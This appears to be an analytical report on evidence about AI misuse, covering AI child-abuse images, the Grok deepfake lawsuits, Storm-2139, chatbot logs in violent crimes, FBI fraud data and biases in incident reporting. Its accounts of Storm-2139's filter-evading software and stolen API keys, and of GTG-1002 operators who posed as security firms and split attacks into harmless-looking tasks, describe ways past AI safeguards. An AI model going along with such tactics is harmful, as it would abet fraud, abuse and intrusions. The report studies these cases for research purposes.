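Courts have sent people to prison for making such images since at least 2023. That November, a federal judge in North Carolina sentenced David Tatum, a child psychiatrist, to 40 years. According to the US Justice Department, he had secretly recorded a minor and used a web-based AI application to turn ordinary photographs of children into sexual images. In October 2024, an English court sentenced Hugh Nelson to 18 years. Nelson had used commercial 3D software with an AI function to make abuse images from photographs of real children, and had taken commissions from people who sent him pictures of children they knew.

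Neither man went to prison for AI images alone. Tatum's recordings and Nelson's encouragement of others to rape children would have been serious crimes without any AI, so the sentences are a poor guide to how courts treat AI images. The public accounts of the two cases don't mention a jailbreak. Both men altered photographs of real children with software that anyone could get.

AI can also complicate prosecutions in which the offender never used it. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which defendants claim that genuine recordings of abuse are AI-generated and that no real child was involved.

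### Sexualised images made with Grok

Most of these offenders used specialised or little-known tools. Grok is a mainstream commercial chatbot, and its image editor was part of the social network X. A stranger could take an ordinary photograph from someone's post, turn it into a sexualised image and circulate it on the same network (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that the number of Grok users jumped suddenly in December 2025, when people discovered how easy this was.

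In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X. According to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), Ofcom cited reports of undressed images of people and sexualised images of children. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X had already announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on the investigation in October.

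Grok's developer had also promised to fix the problem, but an investigation in June still found explicit AI-generated content on the platform, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the subsidiary that makes Grok, formerly called xAI, over Grok's sexual deepfakes. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over the images. The states allege that executives deliberately removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity, in order to attract more users. Virginia alleges in its complaint that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". The attorneys general claim that the images victimised millions of people.

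Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's protections. Oregon makes a further claim, that the companies broke its trade law simply by releasing a chatbot with such weak safeguards. Neither court had resolved its case by early December.

The allegations about motive are the hardest to assess from outside, since they depend on what executives knew and intended. The forum study by Hughes and colleagues provides better evidence for the states' claim that the images were easy to make.

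Many of Grok's users apparently met no refusal, so a jailbreak test would have been largely irrelevant. In its announcement, X treats the problem as users breaking the law, while Oregon treats it as a problem of product design. Both may be right, but only the company could have changed what Grok would produce for millions of people at once.

### Storm-2139

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that the defendants set out to defeat existing safeguards. The suit did not name the defendants at first, but in February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

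Microsoft alleges that the group had three kinds of member. Creators built the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, and users made images with them. The group collected Microsoft customers' API keys and used them to reach the company's Azure OpenAI Service, which included an image generator. Its software also interfered with Microsoft's and OpenAI's measures for blocking harmful images. Users then made thousands of forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

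If Microsoft is right, the group used stolen keys to get past the account checks and its software to get its users past the content filters. Either safeguard might have been enough if it had held. If the filters had worked, people using the stolen keys could have made only permitted images, though still at someone else's expense. Without the keys, the group would have needed accounts that Microsoft could close.

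Storm-2139 is probably the court case that most resembles academic research on jailbreaks. It also shows that end users may need little skill. A few developers worked out how to get around the filters and put the method into software, so the people who made the images did not have to understand it. The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation, which cut off many users at once. Most of this account comes from Microsoft, which has an interest in presenting the group as sophisticated.

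### Violent crimes

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The truck, which he had loaded with fireworks and fuel, exploded and slightly injured seven people. Las Vegas police found his conversations with ChatGPT and described them at a news conference six days later. He had asked about explosives and ammunition, and about what he could legally buy and where.

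The sheriff said this was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI replied that the model had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Police did not describe any jailbreak. Many of the questions were ones a hobbyist or hunter might ask, so there was little reason to refuse them individually, though stateful monitoring might have picked up the pattern.

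ChatGPT probably helped Livelsberger only a little, though it may have saved him some time. He had years of military training, and a search engine would have answered much of what he asked.

Chat records have become evidence in several later cases, but they don't always show that AI helped.

- **Palm Springs, May 2025.** A bomber attacked a fertility clinic in California and died in the explosion. In a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the FBI cited records from an AI chat application in which the bomber had looked for information about explosives.
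- **Los Angeles, January 2025.** Prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire. They alleged that he had asked ChatGPT whether someone is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. They used this to show his state of mind, since he asked it after the fire had begun.
- **Tumbler Ridge, February 2026.** After a mass shooting in this Canadian town, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June for content related to violence. Staff had considered telling the police, but decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

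The Tumbler Ridge case is the most important for safeguards. OpenAI's systems detected the user and the company closed the account about eight months before the shooting, so detection and the ban both worked in the ordinary sense. But the ban only ended the user's access to one product and did nothing about the danger they posed. A stronger refusal would not have reduced that danger. A lower threshold for referring users to police might have, but it would also have sent police to many people who were writing fiction or venting anger. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate how many, because that depends on how many similar accounts it bans.

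### Fraud complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) puts losses from all online crime at $20.9 billion, from more than a million complaints, so complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

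| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,000 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,000 |
| Romance and similar confidence fraud | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,000 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Malware | 42 | $1.2 million | $30,000 |
| Ransomware | 16 | None | None |

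Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses. The FBI describes scammers who use AI to hold thousands of slightly different conversations. It also describes fake investment clubs that use AI-generated videos of celebrities and executives. In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money. Victims lost over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but suffered 39% of the losses.

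SecureWorld calls the $893 million a minimum, because victims often can't tell that a scammer used AI. The FBI similarly concludes that many investment fraud victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, because complaints mentioning AI accounted for less than 8% of the more than $8 billion lost. This is plausible, but the numbers alone don't support it, since the rest of the losses could equally include many scams without AI.

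The figure might also be too high. Someone who lost money to a bogus "AI trading program" may mention AI in a complaint even if the scammers never used any. And when scammers did use AI, they might have stolen much of the money without it. The $893 million is therefore best read as the losses of people who thought AI was involved, and it can't be converted into an estimate of uplift.

The low figures for malware and ransomware are consistent with the companies' accounts of AI-assisted hacking, because victims of a break-in see only the damage and can't tell from it whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Fraud victims, by contrast, may notice an odd voice or an unnatural video.

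The complaints rarely show which safeguards, if any, the scammer faced, because the victim doesn't know which AI system the scammer used. OpenAI's Cambodian cases suggest that there would have been little reason for a chatbot to refuse many of the messages. But a company that offers voice cloning could require proof that the speaker has consented.

### Incidents involving children

Hotlines and courts deal with particular crimes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes a wider view, collecting 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or credibly might have. Of these, 1,143 came from the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the rest came from two other public databases.

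The team gave each incident one code for the harm to an individual child, one for any harm to a wider group, and one for the "failure mode", the mechanism most directly involved. Two people coded the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements.

Failures in how organisations deployed or governed AI accounted for 779 incidents (59%). Misuse accounted for 297 (22%), faults in the model's behaviour for 196 (15%) and failures to protect children's data for 59 (4%). The most common harms to individual children were to their dignity and identity (475 incidents) and their mental health (409). Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together made up 447 incidents, a third of the total.

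In one case from 2023, secondary-school students in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial "nudification" app to make fake nude images of girls in their school. Jiao and colleagues code this as malicious use and argue that controls on the user could not have helped, because the girls never used the app. That goes too far, since the students who made the images did use it, and a proper age check might have stopped them. But they are right on the broader point that the app did what its makers designed it to do, so there was no safeguard to defeat.

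Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models is necessary but not enough to predict the harms most often documented for children. A model may pass every test and still do harm once a company puts it into a companion app for lonely teenagers. They recommend age checks, proof of consent before a system depicts a real person, and mandatory incident reporting.

The figures support this only tentatively. The coders' agreement about failure modes on a sample of 150 incidents was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, firm conclusions require more than 0.80, and the researchers call these findings provisional. The largest failure mode, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), is also vague. Of the 447 sexual incidents, the team put 138 in this category and 100 under malicious use, and other coders might well have divided them differently.

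The title also overstates what the study shows. The team did not record which company made or deployed each system, so it could not check whether the systems involved had done well on any benchmark. The collection is also very broad, and includes incidents that a jailbreak test would not be expected to prevent. In one, a school security system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The conclusion holds for AI and children in general, but the 297 incidents the team classified as misuse are the most relevant to deciding how to prevent it.

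Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, tested safeguards more directly, though on a small scale. She had a language model write 65 harmful requests based on 13 real incidents in education, along with 65 harmless ones, and gave them to three versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of classifiers. Each version caught only about half of the harmful requests. Most of the harmful requests concerned cheating at school, which Llama Guard was probably never meant to catch, so the result is weak evidence about serious harm. It does suggest that a classifier built for obvious dangers won't necessarily recognise subtler ones.

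### Harm to the user

In another of the study's cases, a 14-year-old boy formed an attachment to a Character.AI chatbot over several months and died by suicide. This was not misuse, because he was not trying to harm anyone else or break the law. The researchers attribute the case mainly to a design that encouraged over-reliance on a human-like character. They point out that every message could have followed the safety rules, so a test that scores answers one at a time could have missed the danger.

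Several lawsuits against OpenAI involve both such cases and misuse. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

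Even if the states prove everything they allege, only part of it would be evidence about misuse. Someone who asks for help with an attack is misusing the system, but someone who becomes delusional after weeks of conversation, or follows bad medical advice, is a victim of it. A user planning an attack has a reason to hide his intent and may try a jailbreak, while a victim often states the problem openly.

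OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This is a problem both when users intend to harm others and when they are at risk themselves, and stateful monitoring could help in both cases. The right response to a fraudster is to close the account, but doing that to a suicidal teenager could make matters worse.

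## What does each kind of evidence leave out?

Very different amounts of harm can produce the same number of reports. Before a case enters the record, somebody has to detect it and then make it public. On average, therefore:

reported cases = true cases × chance of detection × chance of disclosure

The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Frauds | State intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 10,000 | 50 |
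| Chance of detection | 5% | 40% |
| Detected cases | 500 | 20 |
| Chance of disclosure | 2% | 50% |
| Reported cases | 10 | 10 |

Someone who read all 20 reports might conclude that fraud and state hacking were equally common, though there were 200 times as many frauds. If the chance of detecting a fraud were 1% instead of 5%, the same ten reports would represent 50,000 frauds. A company can calculate what share of its detected cases it discloses, but it can't calculate its chance of detecting a case unless it knows how many it missed.

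The chances of being caught and written about also vary between cases of the same type. Investigators are more likely to catch a careless fraudster, and more likely to write about one who stole millions. The ten published frauds would probably be larger and more careless than most of the other 9,990.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) split the true cases further in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, into how much people use AI and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. If use doubles and nothing else changes, reports double even though AI is no more dangerous per use. They recommend comparing trends instead of totals, because a constant bias cancels out. An increase from 10 reports to 15 means 50% more cases whether the chance of detection is 5% or 40%, provided it stays the same. That is a big assumption for AI misuse, since companies keep improving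 their detectors. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when experts can't narrow it to within a factor of 100.

### What companies find and publish

Anthropic's warning that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" is about which cases the company chooses to disclose. A company has little reason to write up a routine request to translate a romance scam, so the most common misuse may be the least likely to appear in a threat report.

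Detection has its own bias, because companies find what their detectors look for. According to Anthropic, people who plan influence operations on Claude produce signals that its systems are trained to detect, and each investigation helps improve those systems. This is a sensible way to catch offenders, but the cases it finds next year will tend to resemble this year's, even if offenders have started doing something else. The Central African radio operation had the widest reach of the influence operations that Anthropic rated in that report, and Anthropic first identified it after a tip from investigators at All Eyes on Wagner.

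Companies also have detailed records of only their own services. Anthropic can watch an influence operation being prepared, but it depends on social media data and public reporting to learn what happens after the content is posted.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, points out that the numbers of account bans and reports to NCMEC also depend on how much companies invest in finding violations. A company with no investigators would have nothing to report, so ranking companies by their number of bans could make the most careless one look safest.

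Finally, companies have commercial and political interests in what they publish. A report about a foiled attack makes the company look vigilant and its model look powerful, while one about an attack it missed for a year does neither. Threat reports can also influence regulation, which was one of the complaints about the most disputed report.

### The dispute over the November 2025 espionage report

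Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a group it called GTG-1002 and attributed to the Chinese state. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms, and split their attacks into tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

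Outsiders could not check the claims in Anthropic's report, which contained no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or details of their tools. Investigators of a break-in usually publish these. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organisations use them to find out whether the same group has attacked them.

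CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* covers the reaction to Anthropic's disclosure. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to intervene.

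Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. This partly answers Beaumont, because some outsiders could look for the attackers even if the public could not. It doesn't answer Easterly, because although outsiders can use indicators to confirm that a break-in happened, most of the evidence about how much of the work the AI did is in Anthropic's own logs.

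The 80 to 90% figure also depends on what counts as work. Klein said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, and people built that software. He estimated that without Claude, the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. Team size is a more useful measure of uplift than the percentage, but this is still one company's estimate.

The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement, which had said that the AI made thousands of requests per second. The AI had actually made thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person to have typed each one, but readers had no data from which to work out the right figure themselves.

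The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, who accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which had released many open-weight models, so he also had an interest in the argument. We can't tell from either side's interests whether Anthropic's account of the attack is true.

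Later publications filled some of the gaps. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues reported that GTG-1002 had used techniques from 13 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue, and that it ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system popular with security testers. These details help defenders understand how the attack worked, but don't show how often the AI failed or needed correcting. Guru and colleagues work for Anthropic, so their account is not independent confirmation. Anthropic's September 2026 report does give indicators for several newer cases, including internet addresses and domains that the attackers used, so other defenders can check at least part of those accounts.

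The AI Incident Database lists 34 reports about GTG-1002, but some are news summaries of Anthropic's own report, such as AI News' *Anthropic details cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI* (2025).

A state agency that runs its own model never appears in Anthropic's records, so every group that Anthropic catches is one that took the risk of using Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for Chinese state hackers to use a major American model, since the company was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, but selection bias is a simpler explanation for part of what she found odd.

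### Courts and victims' reports

Courts test evidence more thoroughly than any other source, but they deal almost entirely with identified people. This is a serious gap for deepfakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. In 9.4% of them, nobody knew who had made or used the AI system, and about 80% of those cases involved deepfakes. American court files are also unlikely to cover distant cases, such as a scam compound in Cambodia that targets Indonesians.

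Courts are also slow. Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok's sexualised images almost a year after they began appearing in large numbers. By the time a court establishes what a model did, its developer may have replaced it. Police can release information much faster in a notorious case, as they did after the Las Vegas explosion.

Hotlines and complaint centres record many cases that never reach a court, but a victim or a company first has to recognise that something is wrong. When one company searches harder, its reports can dominate the total, as Amazon's reports about training data did in NCMEC's AI-related total for 2025. Those reports are almost no help in estimating how many people were using AI to abuse children.

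All these sources can easily miss harm that builds up gradually. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that their collection of incidents involving children favours acute, legally visible events, and that growing dependence on a chatbot or subtle persuasion seldom produces a single event to report. They also had no accounts directly from children, since every incident reached them through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform.

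### Why incident counts keep growing

Incident databases are broader than court records, but most of their cases come from the news. The most widely quoted counts are the ones Stanford University's AI Index takes from the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites the index's figure of 149 for 2023. The count therefore grew by about 55% a year.

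Williams and Scurrell may be right to interpret the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can make sure it is safe, but the counts don't establish this. The total in 2025 was 2.4 times the total in 2023. If, for illustration, the use of AI doubled over those two years and an incident became 20% more likely to enter the database, those two changes would produce the whole increase (2 × 1.2 = 2.4) without any change in the harm per use.

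Changes in media attention could also push the count down. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that public interest in AI leads to more reports at first, but that individual incidents get less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that underreporting is probably now the larger effect. In aviation, news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became less frequent, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

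*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tries to separate harm from attention statistically. Its model uses Google search trends to estimate public interest and adjusts for the delay between an incident and its first report. This is better than using raw counts, but people also search for a danger because it has become more common, so adjusting for search interest could remove some of a real increase in harm.

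A few people's habits also affect the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues found that most contributors had submitted one report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, had submitted hundreds. One of them described stopping work on an incident when new articles added no information or when they ran out of time. Almost all the articles are in English. Stanford HAI adds that the database's counts for past years are revised, so the figure for 2025 may still change.

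The OECD's monitor, which collects news automatically in several languages, recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. Both databases show a steep rise, but their agreement is only weak evidence that incidents became more common, because a surge of press interest would raise both counts.

What counts as one incident is also unclear. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026) is a single entry in the monitor but covers Anthropic's entire study of 832 banned accounts. Its AI-generated summary also attributes disruption of critical infrastructure and contributions to major cryptocurrency thefts to the surge in AI-driven attacks, which goes well beyond what Guru and colleagues measured.

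Mengesha and colleagues had the same difficulty counting conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, covering two people, and twelve for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Almost all the difference came from a few entries about large groups of users, one of which used a statement by OpenAI. A single company disclosure can therefore change the total far more than a year of news reports.

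Broad categories can also hide which harm is increasing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, puts intimate deepfakes of individuals in the same category as fraud and scams. A rise in that category could mean more fraud or more intimate deepfakes, which need different safeguards.

Some misuse never becomes news. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that security flaws in AI products may go unreported because the company fixes them quietly or nobody detects the attacker. This affects comparisons between what researchers study and what harms occur. For example, *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database, found that unreliable outputs and bias were the most common problems, and suggested that academics often focus too much on adversarial attacks.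 That comparison is unfair if successful attacks are less likely to reach the press than embarrassing answers, as they almost certainly are.

### Forum posts and academic tests

Evidence from criminal forums is biased by what people choose to disclose. Detection is hardly a problem, because the people posting know what they did. But sellers boast, disappointed beginners complain, and people with a working method keep quiet, so the forum study by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence about failed misuse than about successful misuse.

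Law-abiding users also choose what to post. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on X about AI systems that seemed to scheme against their users. It warns that such posts over-represent dramatic behaviour seen by technically knowledgeable people who are free to discuss it. Professional developers may be bound by confidentiality, and less experienced users may not recognise unusual behaviour.

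Academic researchers know about every attempt in their own experiments, but their choice of which experiments to run and publish introduces bias. They favour attacks that software can repeat cheaply and a judge can score as a success or a failure. Journals and conferences also select for novelty, whereas fraudsters will reuse a trick from 2023 if it still works. Ethics rules allow researchers to study whether a model will write a scam message, but prohibit them from carrying out the scam on real victims.

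*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see this bias. It collects 487 public records of events involving AI agents and similar systems, and labels each with its attack surface, the part of the system where the problem arose. It then compares them with InjecAgent, a prompt injection benchmark whose 1,054 test cases cover only three of the registry's twelve surfaces. Those cases were generated by combining users' tools with attackers' tools, so their large number doesn't mean they vary widely. All of them involve an attacker, whereas 92 of the registry's records describe agents that failed without one.

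The share of the registry's records that involve actual harm depends mostly on how many of each kind of record the team happened to find. Of the 285 records of researchers' demonstrations and reported security flaws, only five involved harm. Of the other 202, which cover attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 did. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved harm. Leaving out one website raised that share to 31%, because none of its 75 records involved harm.

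Differences of this kind can be mistaken for findings about AI. In the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of cases where a person had to approve the agent's actions and in 54% where the agent was fully autonomous. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to conclude that human approval prevents harm. Only two of the approval cases were attacks in the wild or failures without an attacker, compared with 33 of the fully autonomous ones.

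### Safeguards that remove their own evidence

An effective safeguard prevents the misuse cases that would show it is needed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year try to get dangerous help from a model and a classifier stops 99% of them, so ten succeed. If investigators detect 10% of successful attempts and disclose half of those they detect, the public record gains one case every two years, compared with 50 a year without the classifier.

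This survivor problem is hard to solve with public records. Kumar and colleagues tried to record what protection each agent had and whether it worked, but they left this data out of their statistics because too few sources included it. Reports about agents tend to explain what went wrong, and few people write up attacks that a filter stopped.

The same problem affects how to interpret Anthropic's finding that none of the misuse cases in its September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models, apart from one in which somebody copied a model's answers to train another. There are at least five possible explanations:

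- The safeguards on those models stopped offenders or put them off.
- Offenders found the older models good enough, or cheaper.
- Fewer people had access to the strongest models, or had used them for long.
- Offenders did misuse them, and Anthropic missed it.
- Anthropic found cases but did not choose them for the report.

For cyberattacks, the report is evidence against the last of these explanations, because Anthropic says it found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, not just that it published none. The evidence for the other explanations is mixed. Classifiers kept the bird flu researcher on Anthropic's weakest models, which supports the first explanation in biology. GTG-50020's repeated attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model suggest that at least one criminal did not think the older models were good enough. Those attempts failed because access was restricted, which is also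 a safeguard, but not one that a jailbreak test would measure.

Anthropic could help explain the absence of cases by publishing how many people used each model and how many malicious requests it blocked. Many blocked requests and few successful ones would suggest that the safeguards work. Few of either would suggest that offenders had gone elsewhere or that the detectors were missing them. The absence of cases alone is consistent with all three explanations, and it puts only a loose limit on how much misuse there was.

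### What combining sources can correct

Combining sources solves some of these problems fairly well. Careful matching removes duplicates, as when Kumar and colleagues merged 602 candidate records into 487. Other sources can also follow a case after a company loses sight of it. In the False Witness case, OpenAI knew what the scammers wrote, and the FBI knew that the scam was aimed at vulnerable people. An outside account also makes it harder for a company to exaggerate, at least about facts that both can observe.

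In principle, researchers can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose a company knows of 40 fraud operations and the police know of 30, with 12 known to both. The company has found 12 of the 30 police cases, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all operations, there are about 100 in total (40 ÷ 0.4). The company and the police together know of 58, so about 42 are unknown to both.

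This estimate works only if the two lists are independent. If the company tips off the police, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. With 24 shared cases instead of 12, the same calculation gives only 50 operations. If the company mostly catches frauds that begin with a chatbot while the police mostly hear about frauds that use cloned voices, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* combines accident records from several countries but gives no such estimate, because the lists it could have used for comparison were already among its sources.

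Records of AI misuse are even less independent of one another. Companies share intelligence with each other and with the authorities, journalists write about the companies' reports, and databases collect the journalists' articles. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their registry, where you can't tell from the duplicates how many events went undisclosed.

Reporting laws may improve what governments know but add little that researchers can study. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires some providers to report serious incidents but does not require authorities to combine or publish the reports. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a few large developers and the most serious events, and they don't require telling the public either.

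Adding more sources doesn't reveal cases that none of them could have recorded. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model on a home computer, for example, leaves no logs with an AI company. Asking a random sample of people whether they have lost money to fraud would count some of the victims, including those who never told the police. But most victims couldn't say whether AI had written the messages, and nobody could say whether the fraudster would have succeeded without it.

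## Does research effort follow documented harm?

Research effort follows documented harm only loosely, according to the few studies that allow a comparison. Research on AI safety and reports of harm have both grown quickly, but they largely cover different problems. Security researchers mostly study technical weaknesses in models, while incident reports mostly describe biased or false output, system failures, or people using a working model to deceive someone. It is harder to say whether researchers should change course, because papers and incidents are very different units.

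### Security papers, company policies and incidents

The most detailed comparison is in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh. They compared the flaws AI companies ask outsiders to report with those academics study and with the incidents that become public.

Companies use vulnerability disclosure policies to tell outside researchers which flaws they want to hear about and whether they will pay for reports. Of the 264 AI companies in the study, 96 offered no way to report a flaw, and only 48 had a policy that mentioned AI-specific flaws. The policies treated some of these AI-specific flaws very differently from others.

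| Type of flaw | Mentions in policies | Company accepts reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's parameters or design) | 10 | 9 |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 |

The study's figure of 27% for jailbreaks therefore means three companies out of eleven. Most of the 48 companies don't mention jailbreaks at all.

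Google chose not to pay for jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to fix completely. The first reason makes sense in ordinary computer security, where the user is the person to protect, but not for misuse, where the user harms somebody else. A company that won't pay for jailbreak reports may still work on the problem. OpenAI takes reports about AI problems through a separate channel, and Anthropic has expanded its bug bounty to cover safeguards.

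Piao and colleagues started with 359 academic papers on AI security and safety from four leading computer security conferences between 2020 and 2024, and kept 260. Papers on adversarial attacks and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) made up more than 64% of the total, and work on stealing models or reconstructing their training data about a quarter.

The incidents came from the AI Incident Database. The team kept the 320 it could link to 47 of the companies whose policies mention AI (the paper also gives the number as 319). Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems for 25%, and misinformation for 15%. Researchers and companies gave much attention to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), but these fell in categories with less than 10% of the incidents.

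The mismatch depends partly on how the team chose its papers. It left out 99 papers on using AI to detect things, using AI to find software flaws, and usability. Those exclusions make sense for a catalogue of weaknesses in AI, but research on protecting people from scams could easily fall under detection or usability. If all 99 counted as relevant and none concerned adversarial attacks or instruction tuning, the 64% would fall to about 46%. The team also acknowledges that security conferences favour technical work and that other venues publish influential research on AI security.

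The incidents are even less suited to studying misuse, because many have no offender, as when a chatbot gives a racist answer to an ordinary question. The team also kept only incidents linked to 47 companies, which excluded about 800 of the 1,130 it had collected. The excluded cases presumably include many deepfakes made with unknown tools. The study is good evidence that security researchers and the press are concerned with different problems, but weak evidence about whether research follows misuse.

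Its comparison of growth is also misleading, because the incidents go back to 2011 and the papers only to 2020. The years 2023 and 2024 account for 45% of the incidents and 46% of the papers, which makes research seem to have kept pace. At constant rates, those two years would contain about 14% of the incidents and 40% of the papers, so incidents rose sharply while papers grew modestly.

### What developers and researchers warn about

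*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared recorded harms with the risks developers warn about in model cards, the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections still contained the template's unanswered request for information. The remaining sections gave 37,401 warnings, including repeats.

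The team used the MIT Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, to represent researchers' views. It used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database to represent documented harms.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
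| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Security weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them made up 6% of the researchers' risks but only 1% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers tend to overlook malicious use, probably because it depends on human behaviour that is hard to predict.

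The gap for developers is large, but model cards are mainly for people who want to use the model properly. A card is more likely to mention that the model handles long texts badly than to list crimes it could be used for. One video model's card did warn that the model "outputs realistic faces", but Rao and colleagues point out that this is too vague to help anyone prevent a particular harm.

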